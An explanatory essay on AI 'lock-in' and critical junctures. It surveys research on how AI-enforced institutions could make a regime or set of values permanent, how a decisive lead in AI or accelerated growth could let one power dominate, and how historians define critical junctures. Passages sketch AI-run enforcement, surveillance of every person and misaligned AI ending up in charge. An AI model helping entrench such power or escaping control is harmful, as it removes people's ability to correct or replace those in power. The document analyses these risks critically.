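# Critical junctures in the AI transition: when arrangements could become permanent

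## What would it mean for an arrangement to become permanent, and why might AI allow it?

No government, constitution or empire has lasted unchanged for more than a small part of human history. Some researchers who study advanced artificial intelligence (AI) argue that AI systems that do the work of people could keep a political order, a set of values or a division of resources in place for millions of years. If so, a few short periods when people's choices determine what lasts, known as critical junctures, would matter far more than the years around them. Possible junctures include the first decisive lead in AI capability, the first international settlement on AI, the first large claims to resources in space, and the transfer of soldiering and policing from people to machines.

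### Lock-in and persistent path-dependence

Such permanence is usually called "lock-in". *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) defines a feature of the long-run future as locked in at a particular time if there was notable uncertainty beforehand about how it would turn out, and afterwards only a much smaller set of outcomes has any real probability. Human extinction would qualify, and so would independent groups setting off to settle space in different directions, if nobody could ever again coordinate them all.

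The probabilities in this definition are those that an imagined observer would assign after watching millions of civilisations like ours, without being able to predict the weather or the DNA of people not yet born. Someone can therefore say that a constitution has a 50 per cent chance of being very stable, meaning that they are unsure whether this observer would expect it to last.

The philosopher Toby Ord had a more intuitive definition. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman quote him as saying that lock-in happens when key aspects of civilisation's future are "almost impossible to change". The bad cases that Ord (2020) had in mind in *The precipice* were extinction, a collapse without recovery, and a dystopia without escape. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman reject his wording because it raises the question of who is unable to make the change. If a ruler with an army of loyal machines could abolish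 the regime at any time but never will, his subjects cannot change it, but he can. Similarly, if machines were designed to dislike a certain reform, it is unclear whether they are unable to make it or only unwilling. A definition based on uncertainty avoids this problem, since the regime is very unlikely to end either way. But the three admit that this definition does not distinguish a rash decision to freeze somebody's current best guess from the settled view of a society that has reflected for a long time and remains open to persuasion.

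William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research institute Forethought, thinks "lock-in" an awkward term for related reasons and prefers the one in the title of his essay, *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He was answering a common objection to long-range planning, that the effects of present actions "wash out" over time unless they prevent extinction. An effect escapes the objection if it meets three conditions:

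- It is path-dependent: it could easily not have occurred had history gone another way.
- It is extremely persistent: in expectation it lasts for a meaningful share of civilisation's lifetime.
- It is predictable in its value: it changes how good one should expect the future to be, even the very distant future.

Society can keep changing under lock-in. MacAskill gives the example of a world in which either the United States or China becomes dominant after the creation of superintelligent AI. The system of government might change greatly in either case, yet which country came out ahead could still alter what one should expect thousands of years later. Under the uncertainty definition, he regards lock-in as a large amount of predictable path-dependence, with no sharp boundary because nobody has fixed how much uncertainty is "notable".

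### The AI terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can do all tasks at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person, the standard used in *AGI and Lock-in*. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) require only performance above the 90th percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. AI could meet their standard without capable robots, so forecasts for "AGI" may differ by years simply because forecasters define it differently.

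An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI capability caused by AI improving AI. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, say it starts when AI systems can themselves design and build more capable ones. An industrial explosion is the physical counterpart, very fast growth caused by AI and robots building more AI and robots. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates from standard data on US industry that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year.

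Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it and transforms the economy. Estimates vary widely. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* reports a March 2025 estimate by Tom Davidson, of Forethought, that AI would most likely compress three years of AI progress, and possibly as many as ten, into one year. These figures are projections from models of research and industry, and nobody has observed AI-driven feedback loops at full strength.

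### How an AI-run institution could last

Regimes have ended for a few recurring reasons, and an institution built to last would have to deal with all of them. Outsiders invade, or set an example that the regime's own members envy. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years before it lost a war. Leaders age and die, insiders rebel, and new technology favours new values, as the printing press helped Protestantism to spread. Ageing may matter less than one would guess. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite a then unpublished analysis by Anders Sandberg in which the average dictator would hold power only four years longer if nobody aged.

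MacAskill gives an example of how AI might make an arrangement permanent. In this scenario, one country, company or alliance has military dominance over the world after AGI and wants a particular constitution to hold indefinitely. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution, with the goal of enforcing it. It then either lets that AGI govern or designs all military and police machines to obey the constitution and consult the AGI in doubtful cases. It keeps copies of the AGI's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, in several places. From time to time it reloads the original to check that successors that have been learning on the job still hold to the founding purpose. MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could consult the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton.

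**Storing the goals.** A written constitution records only part of what its drafters wanted. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a dilemma that a new technology creates. A trained model could answer such questions, and its makers could first talk it through as many hard cases as they liked. The goals therefore need not be simple. They could be a ban on certain weapons, reverence for one religion, a rule that all large decisions go to a vote, or whatever a particular group of people would have wanted.

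Digital redundancy, an old and well-understood technique, can keep an institution's data intact. If a fault corrupts any single copy of a bit with probability p, and faults strike the copies independently, then a majority of three copies is wrong with a probability of about 3p², and a majority of five with about 10p³. If p is one in a thousand, those probabilities are about three in a million and one in a hundred million. Protecting long computations takes more hardware, but the extra amount grows only with the logarithm of the number of operations. These figures assume that faults are independent, but an earthquake can damage every machine in a building at once, so the institution has to spread its copies around the world. Only a global catastrophe or a deliberate attack could then remove them all.

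**Checking for drift.** Error correction ensures that a machine runs its program faithfully, but it doesn't prevent changes that arise from running the program. An AI system that governs must keep learning, and if its values are spread through the rest of its thinking, as people's seem to be, learning could shift them. Finnveden and his co-authors propose repeatedly going back to the original system. When the institution faces a hard decision, it starts a fresh copy, gives it the facts it needs to judge the case, and takes its verdict. Since the choice and order of the facts could sway the answer, the institution starts many copies, briefs each one differently and compares the results. It often resets systems that do routine work to a tested state, and it has less experienced systems supervise those that need long experience. If some argument keeps unsettling the copies, a cautious institution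 can keep them away from it. At the extreme, it could halt philosophy or all technological change.

AI could let an institution do without human supporters. Many regimes fell because soldiers or security forces launched a coup or allowed one. If AI systems that shared the institution's goals did this work instead, it would no longer face that risk. A popular uprising would then face an institution able to field more loyal agents than there are people. The institution could also, in principle, assign an AI to watch each person. The paper gives a 2022 price of about $10 an hour for computing power that probably matches or exceeds a human brain's. Round the clock, that comes to nearly $88,000 a year for each person watched, far more than any state could pay for its whole population. The paper's case that this would be affordable rests on computing getting much cheaper and society much richer,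 though it also suggests that far less surveillance would be enough.

All of this assumes a dominant power at the start. The strongest claim in *AGI and Lock-in* is about an institution that a large majority of the world's economic and military powers have agreed to set up and arm. MacAskill relaxes this condition somewhat. A single country could set up such an institution at home, and it would last if the country later became dominant or kept a stable share of world power. Two countries could also bind themselves by a treaty that machines enforce, if each could verify what the other's machines were built to obey.

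Robin Hanson, an economist, doubts both the dominance and the stability. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a 2022 review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* on his blog Overcoming Bias, he argued that immortality alone produces neither. Firms, cities and nations are roughly immortal, yet their values change a great deal, and software is immortal but degrades over time. He also thought that MacAskill had assumed a takeover by one power, supported only by the scenario of a very sudden leap in AI capability.

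The comparison with firms is weaker than it looks, because no firm can revive its founder unchanged and ask him to judge his successors. The comparison with software is harder to dismiss. Programs often fail because their surroundings change while they stay the same, and a revived founding model would likewise have to apply old goals to an unfamiliar world. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman concede that in such a world it can be unclear whether a change is drift or a proper response to new facts. Their fallback is stagnation, which only an institution without rivals could sustain.

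*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that alignment, the match between an AI system's goals and those its makers intend, decays unless institutions keep adding oversight. It also argues that using AI to verify AI produces false confidence, because the two systems share the same priors and so the same blind spots. A majority vote among many copies of an AI cancels random errors, which is all that *AGI and Lock-in* claims for it, but it doesn't remove errors the copies share. A flaw in the original model would survive along with everything else, so an order could last for a very long time without being the one its founders meant to build.

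### How sure the proponents are

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider their argument solid on preserving information and on defending a dominant institution against disasters and rebels. They are less certain about making AI systems that share the institution's goals and keeping them that way. They know of no credible objection to total stability, but they have no argument that identifies and excludes every source of drift. They suspect that people could solve the alignment problem with enough time and effort, partly because a dominant institution would need to solve only an easier version of it. Its AI systems would need only human-level ability and values close to the founders', and they could be slow and expensive. If people deploy AGI widely without solving even that version, the three expect misaligned AI to end up in charge rather than a return to ordinary politics.

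Their confidence also depends on the timescale. They are most confident about stability lasting millions of years on Earth, because a society willing to give up growth and invention could avoid most causes of change. For a trillion years, leaving aside encounters with alien civilisations, they think a stable society is more likely than not to be possible, and that the arguments support a probability of at least 20 per cent.

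These claims are only about what is feasible. The three allow that almost nobody might choose to build an institution whose goals they could not later revise, and they see agreement among rival powers as a larger obstacle than expense. MacAskill goes further and thinks it reasonably likely that events within present lifetimes will have persistent effects, since people with power have so often tried to keep it. Relying on judgement rather than a model, he expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover. Holden Karnofsky, whose essays argue that this could be the most important century in history, was more guarded in 2021. He called lock-in one of the weakest points of his case and admitted that he had treated it thinly, though he still considered it a real possibility.

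### Why the date matters

MacAskill's 2022 book compares the present to molten glass, which people can still shape but which will keep its form, good or bad, once it cools. A critical post on the book, Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), calls the claims behind this image contentious: that society is plastic now, that people can shape its future values, and that history runs from early plasticity to later rigidity. In place of the general claim about history, the argument about AI needs only the narrower one that the means of making an arrangement permanent do not exist yet but may exist later.

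Before that date, advantages decay as heirs disagree, allies defect and neighbours catch up. An order that dominates the world a century before the tools arrive has to survive until then to benefit from them. After that date, whoever holds power can use the tools to keep it, so the laws, borders and holdings of that moment can persist for reasons that have little to do with their merits. MacAskill suggests that the drafters of the US Constitution might turn out to have shaped the very distant future in this way. Their values have survived in modified form for some 250 years, and if the United States reached superintelligence first and built AI-enforced institutions on those values, the drafters' influence would continue.

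Even if society avoids a permanent state for now, it will eventually enter one if it has some fixed chance of doing so each year. At one chance in a thousand per year, the probability that it is still not in one is about 37 per cent after 1,000 years and under 1 per cent after 5,000. A fixed chance is a strong assumption, but Finnveden and his co-authors argue that if the chance fell to almost nothing and stayed there, that would suggest that at least some minimal stabilisation had already happened.

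The date also does not have to coincide with the invention of AGI. The three do not claim that stable institutions would be feasible immediately afterwards, since the stabilising features could take longer to develop. But an institution need not be perfectly stable at the start. It could secure its survival for a few decades, then use that time to secure it for a few centuries, which MacAskill calls lock-in escape velocity. The last chance to change an arrangement could therefore pass before anyone has the technology to make it permanent.

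## What makes a moment a critical juncture?

Political scientists use the term "critical juncture" for a period in which a few choices settle what comes later. In 1967 Seymour Martin Lipset and Stein Rokkan traced the party systems of western Europe back to three "crucial junctures" in each nation's history. Later scholars applied the idea to welfare states, labour unions, constitutional law and the end of the Cold War, mostly without defining it precisely. In *The Study of Critical Junctures* (2007), Capoccia and Kelemen tried to do so.

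"The Study of Critical Junctures" (Capoccia and Kelemen, 2007) defines a critical juncture as a relatively short period in which people's choices are substantially more likely to affect a particular outcome than before or afterwards. Economic, cultural and organisational pressures normally leave politicians few options. During a juncture those pressures relax, so people in power have more options and their choices have larger consequences. Their choice then starts a process that reinforces itself and narrows the options again.

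Their model case is Germany in January 1933. In his book on that month, the historian Henry Ashby Turner concluded that a return to full democracy was no longer possible but a military regime still was. Much of the army was hostile to Hitler, and his party was losing votes. Barely a dozen men made the decisions that mattered, and Turner judged from newly available documents that they were free to decide otherwise. If they had only been carrying out the wishes of powerful interests behind the scenes, the month would not have been a critical juncture, however dramatic it was.

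### Critical for what, and for how long?

Anyone who calls a period critical has to name the institution concerned. A few years may transform a country's party system without changing its form of government, and a single institution can face a juncture while the institutions around it are stable. "The AI transition is a critical juncture" is therefore too vague to check. The right sort of claim would be that the next five years will decide which states control the most capable AI.

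The period must also be short compared with what follows. Capoccia and Kelemen say that a decade might count as a juncture for an outcome a century later, but not for an outcome one year later. Claims about permanence meet this test too easily, because all of recorded history is short compared with a million years. Capoccia and Kelemen also argue, more usefully here, that the longer a period lasts, the more likely it is that old or new constraints will limit people's choices.

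A critical juncture can end without change. If people seriously considered a different arrangement, could have adopted it and narrowly did not, the period was still critical. Capoccia and Kelemen call this a near miss. Studying only the cases that ended in change introduces selection bias. Capoccia's earlier work on interwar Europe avoided this by comparing democracies that broke down with democracies whose leaders made decisions that helped save them.

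Capoccia and Kelemen also differ from the economists who inspired much of this literature, because they look for the decisions of powerful people rather than an accumulation of small accidents. Brian Arthur imagined an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may use either side of the road. Chance events, such as a dog running into the road, lead more drivers to choose one side, and eventually everyone drives on it. In Europe, governments had much more influence over which side people used. Paris introduced a keep-right rule in 1794, and Napoleon's conquests carried it to much of the continent.

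### What loosens constraints, and what decides the result

Soifer's *What is a Critical Juncture?* (2009) separates permissive conditions, which loosen the limits on what people can do, from productive conditions, which lead different cases to different outcomes while those limits are loose. The divergence marks a critical juncture only if something reinforces it after the limits tighten again. In Germany, the social and political crisis would count as a permissive condition and the bargaining among Turner's dozen men as a productive one. A sudden jump in AI capability might loosen the limits on many states at once, but what they did with that freedom would depend on other conditions, such as who was ahead and which agreements already existed.

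Scholars disagree about how much of a critical juncture's outcome is settled beforehand. Capoccia's *Critical Junctures*, a later review of the field, describes a group of scholars who give most weight to conditions that existed before the juncture. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, for example, argue that a major shock magnifies small differences between countries' institutions until the countries diverge. On this view, efforts to shape the outcome should begin well before the shock.

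Capoccia answers with cases in which the background conditions were present but did not determine the outcome. Demand for parliamentary reform in Britain had existed since the middle of the eighteenth century, but the Reform Act came only in 1832, and in Thomas Ertman's account the personal choices of Peel and Wellington were central. Stathis Kalyvas studied the Catholic parties of western Europe, which the Church and conservative politicians had both opposed. The parties were a by-product of the steps both groups took against anticlerical liberals. No such party formed in France, where the conditions also looked right.

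These cases show that background conditions were not enough, but they don't show how much those conditions contributed. According to Capoccia, Soifer takes no side on how much choice and structure each matter. The Catholic parties are a useful warning for AI, because rival governments or companies could also end up with a lasting arrangement that none of them wanted.

### A score for criticalness

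Scholars often disagree about which of two moments in the same history was the decisive one. To clarify such disputes, Capoccia and Kelemen suggest a score that combines how far a juncture raised the probability of the outcome with how long its effect lasted relative to its own length:

criticalness = (P₁ − P₀) / (1 − ln P₁) × ln(T₁ / T₀)

Here P₀ is the lowest probability of the outcome just before or during the juncture, and P₁ is its probability afterwards. T₀ is the length of the juncture, T₁ is the time from its end to the outcome, and ln is the natural logarithm. The denominator equals 1 if the outcome has become certain and grows as P₁ falls, so the score is higher for junctures that leave little doubt about the outcome.

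Suppose a two-year window raises the probability of some lasting arrangement from 0.1 to 0.6. The first part of the formula gives 0.5 / 1.51, or about 0.33. If the effect lasts 1,000 years, T₁/T₀ is 500, its logarithm is about 6.2, and the score is about 2.1. If the effect lasts a million years, the logarithm is about 13.1 and the score is about 4.3.

These examples treat T₁ as the length of the effect, as Capoccia and Kelemen do when they set one month in 1933 against the twelve years of Nazi rule. With the same invented probabilities, that month would score about 1.6. The scores differ so little because of the logarithm, which Capoccia and Kelemen added so that junctures in the distant past would not get the highest scores despite having changed the odds only slightly. That is sensible for historians, but it almost hides the difference between twelve years and a thousand, which is central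 to arguments about permanence.

The formula uses the lowest probability, rather than the one before the crisis, so the score reflects near misses. If a constitution's chance of survival falls from 90 per cent to 30 per cent in a crisis and then recovers to 95 per cent, comparing before and after would show a gain of 5 points, but the formula uses the gain of 65 points from the lowest point.

The score does not account for how good or bad the outcome is. It also leaves out choice, which is the core of the definition, so an earthquake would score as highly as a decision that raised the probability by the same amount. If the outcome follows immediately, T₁ is zero and the formula breaks down. The most serious problem is that nobody can observe the probabilities. Capoccia and Kelemen call the model a heuristic device and say that historians need not calculate scores with it. The 2.1 and 4.3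 above therefore illustrate how the formula behaves and do not measure any real window.

They apply it to the legal history of the European Union without using any numbers. Article 177 of the Treaty of Rome let national courts ask the European Court of Justice how to interpret European law. A low-level German customs official had suggested it, and the governments that signed the treaty did not foresee its effect. The article brought the court a steady flow of cases and gave national judges an ally in their own disputes, which over time helped turn the treaty into something close to a federal constitution. In 1963 and 1964 the court ruled that European law gives individuals rights in national courts and overrides conflicting national laws.

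Capoccia and Kelemen rate the rulings as much less critical than the article, though the rulings look more momentous. The court always had a motive to make them and plenty of cases in which to do so, so if it had not ruled then, it might well have ruled later. The doctrines also did not take hold across the member states until 1979. A practical test for any supposed juncture is therefore whether the same choice would soon have come up again. If so, missing it would have mattered little.

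### Tipping points and slow change

A tipping point differs from a critical juncture, though people often use the terms interchangeably. Capoccia and Kelemen use "tipping point" for the moment when a long-building cause crosses a threshold and produces rapid change. Somebody might still have prevented the change at the last minute, but it had been growing more likely all along, and no brief period offered much more influence over the outcome than the years around it. A gradual loss of human influence to AI systems would look more like this than like a critical juncture. People who expect a juncture may therefore delay acting while they wait for a dramatic moment that never comes.

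Kathleen Thelen and Wolfgang Streeck question how often founding moments matter. They accept that some institutions change in bursts, but they and others have documented many that changed through layering, in which people add new rules on top of old ones, or conversion, in which people reinterpret existing rules to serve new purposes. Capoccia explains that this work treats an institution as an arena where groups constantly struggle, rather than a settled balance. If the groups can keep bending the rules, there is little reason to study in detail how the rules began.

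Steven Levitsky and Victoria Murillo add that much of the theory assumes the stable, well-enforced rules of rich democracies. Where governments enforce rules unevenly and replace them often, people do little to adapt to them, so the rules stay easy to overturn and a founding choice has little lasting effect.

Both objections depend on people: rules drift because officials, judges and politicians reinterpret them, and stay weak because officials do not enforce them. An AI-enforced constitution would leave much less room for reinterpretation or lax enforcement. If one proved workable, founding moments would matter more than they have in the past. Otherwise, the gradualists' evidence would be a good reason to doubt that any AI settlement will stay as its founders left it.

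### When the window closes

A juncture can close before the tools to make an arrangement permanent exist, because a group can use each period in power to secure a longer one. This is called lock-in escape velocity. In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill gives the example of a world government whose leaders at first expect to hold power for 10 years, use that time to secure another 20, and then use those to secure another 40. What gets locked in can also grow. A group might begin by merely keeping power and only later fix particular laws, or the world might agree on a few minimal moral norms that lead, step by step, to much more. MacAskill thinks it likely that somebody could already achieve escape velocity.

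Because the periods double in length, only 17 of them cover more than a million years. With a 95 per cent chance of surviving each period, the regime would have about a 42 per cent chance of lasting through all 17. If the chance per period were 90 per cent, that figure would drop to 17 per cent, and if it were 99 per cent, it would rise to 84 per cent. A constant risk per period ends every regime eventually, so to hold power indefinitely, the rulers must keep reducing the risk even as the periods get longer. If the risk started at 10 per cent and halved each period, they would have about an 81 per cent chance of never losing power.

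By the same arithmetic, the founding would be the juncture if the regime were very likely to survive each period. At 95 per cent per period, surviving the first one raises the chance of lasting a million years only from 42 to 44 per cent, so most of the jump in probability comes when the regime takes power. At 50 per cent, its chance of surviving all 17 periods is less than one in 100,000. The founding then settles very little, and each renewal is a new contest, much as Thelen and Streeck would expect.

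No known regime has become more secure at anything like the rate MacAskill's argument requires. Many rulers have extended their power for a decade or two, which supports its first step. The later steps depend on AI doing what past guards, heirs and officials could not.

### Is it plausible that the decisive time is now?

The claim that a decisive period is near invites an obvious doubt, since the future may be very long and most times cannot be the most important. In 2011 the philosopher Derek Parfit wrote that "we live during the hinge of history". MacAskill (2020) argued in *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?* that this is quite unlikely in the sense that matters for action. He defines a time's influence as how much expected good a person can do by spending a unit of resources directly at that time, rather than investing it. He asks whether people alive today are among the very most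 influential out of an astronomical number who will ever live.

MacAskill says that, before looking at any evidence, you should treat yourself as a random pick from everyone who will ever live (the self-sampling assumption). If a hundred trillion people are still to come, the chance that you are among the million most influential is one in 100 million. If a trillion trillion are to come, it is one in a million trillion. Raising the chance from one in 100 million to one in ten would take evidence that favours the hypothesis that you are among them by a factor of about 10 million. A randomised trial that just reaches the usual standard of significance provides a factor of around 3, and a factor of 100 counts as decisive. The arguments about AI and extinction are informal, so MacAskill thinks it far more likely that their reasoning is wrong than that they provide evidence this strong.

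He gives an early example of the mistake he fears. Li Si, a minister of the Chinese state of Qin, urged his king to conquer the rival states because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages". The Qin dynasty fell within two decades of unifying China, but imperial rule lasted for about two thousand years. Li Si was wrong about the dynasty but much less wrong about the form of government, so a claim that a moment is a critical juncture has to name the institution it concerns.

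MacAskill also argues that our successors will probably use resources better than we can, because knowledge and moral understanding should keep improving. A well-educated European in 1600 believed that witches raised storms and had no way of knowing how long the future might be, so he would have done better to pass his money on to us.

He concedes that the present is unusual in two ways. Humanity still lives on one planet, where a single group can reach everyone, and the economy is growing at a rate that cannot last. After 10,000 years of even 2 per cent annual growth, the economy would have to produce 10¹⁹ times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the most influential time falls in a period of unusually fast growth, there is at least a 10 per cent chance that it falls within the present 10,000 years or so. But this doesn't make our own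 lifetimes a more likely candidate than the next few centuries.

In *The Hinge of History Hypothesis*, Mogensen (2022) objects that MacAskill's version of the hypothesis assumes humanity survives our time, whereas Parfit thought our time important because humanity might not. If the size of the future population is uncertain, the prior should be the average of the odds across the possible populations, and short futures contribute most to that average. A 10 per cent chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion is the last gives a prior of at least about one in 77,000, which is thirteen orders of magnitude above one in a million trillion. The evidence would still have to favour the hypothesis by a factor of more than 8,000 to raise its probability to one in ten, but this is far less than the lower prior would require.

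The correction supports arguments about extinction much more than arguments about lock-in, because it raises the prior only through the possibility that few people are still to come. Lock-in matters most if vast numbers of people live under the arrangement, and in that case the prior is as small as MacAskill said.

A better reply for lock-in is that if nothing important can change after some event, nobody who lives later can have much influence, however many of them there are. At the earlier example's rate of one chance in a thousand per year, such an event has about a 9.5 per cent chance of happening within the next century, whatever the size of the future population. Nobody knows the real rate, but estimating it means studying technology and politics, and does not require evidence that favours the hypothesis by a factor of millions.

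Toby Ord proposed a prior that gives earlier people a higher chance of being the most influential. MacAskill replied that Ord's version depends heavily on which people one counts and would have predicted that the most influential people were very likely in the past. He also notes that earlier centuries are more likely to come before any lock-in, but sets this aside because his model counts it in the discount rate. That is a fair choice for someone deciding whether to give money now or later, but someone asking whether a juncture is near is mostly asking when lock-in might happen.

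The term "influential" has problems of its own. Mogensen points out that MacAskill counts recruiting more altruists as investment but seems to count lasting changes in values as direct spending, with no clear principle for telling them apart. How influential past people were depends heavily on this distinction, because they shaped the people who came after them. The definition also makes influence depend on knowledge. A hunter-gatherer who could have changed the whole future without knowing it lived at what MacAskill calls a pivotal time, but was not influential. The customs official behind Article 177 was in much the same position, yet his suggestion was part of a textbook critical juncture.

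A period is a critical juncture if it matters more than the years around it for a particular outcome, even if it isn't the most important time in history. MacAskill considers the weaker claim that our time is enormously influential but not the most influential, and responds that altruists should then save their resources for a more influential time later. That advice works only if people can still change the outcome at that point. His base rate is a good reason to distrust anyone who names the decisive year, but a much weaker reason to doubt that some arrangement could become permanent this century.

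### Four candidate moments

The four moments usually proposed for the AI transition fit the definition to different degrees. A decisive lead fits best if AI research speeds up sharply, because a small advantage could then quickly become overwhelming. A founding settlement has the closest historical parallels, and a volume edited by Collier and Munck includes a chapter on postwar settlements as critical junctures. Early claims in space would be critical only if territory there is much easier to hold than to take. Transferring enforcement to machines fits least well, since governments could replace soldiers and police a few at a time over many years without any single decision standing out.

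| Candidate moment | Outcome to name | What would loosen constraints | What would shape the result | How short is the window? | What would a near miss look like? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First decisive lead in AI | Whether one actor can prevail over all others combined | AI that speeds up its own improvement | Who leads, how fast rivals catch up, what the leader wants | Possibly months or a few years; much longer if progress is steady | Rivals catch up, or the leader declines to use its advantage |
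| First international settlement on AI | The founding rules and the rules for changing them | A crisis or shared danger that makes the main powers willing to bargain | Who takes part, and whether each side can check what the other's machines obey | Short for the talks, perhaps decades for the rules to take hold | Talks come close to agreement and fail, and existing bodies carry on |
| First large claims in space | Which groups hold most resources beyond Earth | Spacecraft able to build industry on arrival | Whether claims go to the first arrivals, to the highest bidders or by agreed shares | Short if claims are easy to defend; otherwise later wars and bargains reopen the question | States come close to a division, then postpone it before anyone settles |
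| Transfer of enforcement to machines | Whether rulers still need people to carry out their orders | Machines able to do the work of soldiers, police and officials | Whose orders the machines obey, and who can change that | Probably long and gradual, so closer to a tipping point unless an emergency compresses it | A government prepares to replace its forces, then keeps people in the posts that matter |

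## When would one actor's lead in AI become decisive?

A lead in AI is decisive if the leader could prevail over all its rivals combined, whether or not it chooses to. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom called this a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning technological and other advantages great enough for complete world domination. Past leaders in technology have usually lost their lead before it gave them that much power. People disagree about how large an AI lead could grow before rivals caught up, and what the leader could do in the meantime.

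According to Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail*, superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) will give a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only to that of nuclear weapons. Sceptics reply that sudden jumps in technology are very rare and that one project is very unlikely to out-invent the rest of the world. They expect something closer to the Industrial Revolution, in which trade and theft spread new methods among many competitors.

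Kokotajlo (2019) described and disputed this sceptical view in AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*. In his toy model, each research project decides whether to publish each innovation or keep it secret, and can use its own secrets plus everything public. Suppose the leader makes 10 innovations a month and hides them all, while its rivals together make 30 a month and publish them. After a year the leader can use 480 innovations and the rivals 360, although the leader produced only a quarter of the total. The rivals need four more months to reach 480. Kokotajlo thought that hoarding might put one project between 0.3 and 3 years ahead. Hoarding works only while the innovations stay secret. If the rivals stole half of the leader's innovations as they appeared, the lead after a year would be under two months.

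### The arithmetic of a lead

The value of a few months' lead depends on the shape of the growth curve. If capability doubles every four months and a rival reaches each level three months after the leader, the leader's advantage stays at a factor of 2^(3/4), or about 1.7, even as both grow quickly.

The result changes if growth itself speeds up, as it would in an intelligence explosion. In the simplest such curve, capability is proportional to 1/(time left), where the time left runs down to a date at which the formula gives infinity. Each doubling then takes half as long as the one before, and the leader's advantage is

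lead factor = (time left + lag) / time left

with the time left measured for the leader. A year before the limit, a three-month lag gives 15/12, or 1.25. A month before, it gives 4. A week before, it gives 14, since three months is about 13 weeks.

| Growth curve | Three-month lag | Six-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| Steady doubling every four months | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| 1/(time left), a year before the limit | 1.25 | 1.5 |
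| 1/(time left), a month before the limit | 4 | 7 |
| 1/(time left), a week before the limit | 14 | 27 |

Nearly all of the gap opens up at the end. An observer who measured it a year before the limit would find the leader ahead by a smaller factor than under steady doubling, and could reasonably conclude that the race was close.

No real quantity reaches infinity. Chip factories take years to build, power stations have a fixed output, and some experiments run only as fast as the physical world allows. Suppose both sides hit a hard ceiling at the level the curve reaches one month before its limit date. The leader's advantage would peak at a factor of 4 and disappear three months later, when the rival reached the same ceiling, so the leader would have only those three months to turn it into something lasting. If instead each side's growth rate stopped rising at that level, and each kept doubling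 about every three weeks, the leader's advantage would climb to a factor of about 20 and stay there.

These factors apply to whatever is growing, such as the amount of research that AI systems do in a day. Four times as much research doesn't imply four times as much military power, and nobody has a reliable way to convert one into the other.

### How long are current leads?

Published estimates from 2025 put the gap between the United States and China in months. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney wrote that China was only about six months behind and that AI capabilities had been advancing at a digestible pace since 2022, so they doubted that any country would get far ahead. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, did not contest the estimate but thought that a country which fully automated its AI research could leap ahead even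 from a gap that small. In the table, a six-month gap is a factor of 2.8 on one curve and 27 near the end of the other, so it is consistent with both views.

An estimate from 2025 is a weak guide to the gap in late 2026. Such comparisons are also usually based on released models, so they leave out systems that companies run privately. That omission would matter most if a company were using its best system for research. A national lead also differs from one actor's lead. Several American companies compete at the frontier, so no single decision-maker would hold the American advantage unless one of the companies or the government took control of the others.

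### Could one country outgrow the rest?

A lead in AI might become decisive without the leader attacking anybody. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines whether the leading country could become so much richer than all others that it dominated them without breaking any international norm. The analysis does not cover military intervention.

Countries that grow at the same steady rate keep their relative sizes. If American output is eight times British output today, it will still be eight times as large in a century. In an industrial explosion, however, growth would accelerate. Forethought represents this with the equation

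Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is a country's starting output and k is the same for everyone. This is the 1/(time left) curve again, with the limit at time 1/(kY₀), so a larger economy reaches its limit sooner. Suppose one bloc starts with 60 per cent of world output and the other with 40, and the larger bloc's limit is 20 years away. The smaller bloc's limit is then 30 years away. After ten years the larger bloc has 67 per cent of the total, after nineteen years 92 per cent, and about five weeks before its limit 99 per cent. Forethought notes that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth significantly, and without acceleration the argument fails at the start.

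Trade makes it harder for one country to pull away from the rest. If the United States has a quarter of world output and everyone else trades freely, the other three quarters behave as the larger economy and outgrow it. A country or trading bloc therefore needs more than half of world output before it can pull away. Forethought thinks the United States could reach that level through its lead in AI. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. A share of a quarter cannot rise eightfold, but the same increase in the ratio of American to foreign output, from 1:3 to 8:3, would take the American share to about 70 per cent. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

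No country makes everything it needs. If America were cut off from ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print advanced chips, it would have to work out how to build those machines itself. Forethought imagines a sudden break in trade that cuts every country's output to a third of its previous level. A country with over half of world output would still have over half afterwards, and if its economy doubled every year or faster, it would soon make up the loss. The threat of such a break might be enough to win it trade terms that preserved its lead.

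The objection Forethought finds hardest to answer is that followers can copy the leader. Countries behind the frontier can adopt what others have discovered, which is how Japan and China grew so fast in the twentieth century. OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model, with one graph of performance against computing power, made it much easier for others to build similar systems. Buyers can take robots and chips apart and train their own models on the outputs of any model sold to them.

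Ordinary commerce would have the same effect. Most of the world's workers, factories and machines are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn most by selling their systems' advice to, say, German manufacturers. The new robots would then be in Germany and would build the next generation there. To stop this, a government would have to ban some of its own companies' most profitable sales. Forethought concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only through a concerted effort to block the spread of technology, most likely by a US-led bloc extending its export controls on AI chips. A small group that had seized power inside the state might also try to block the spread.

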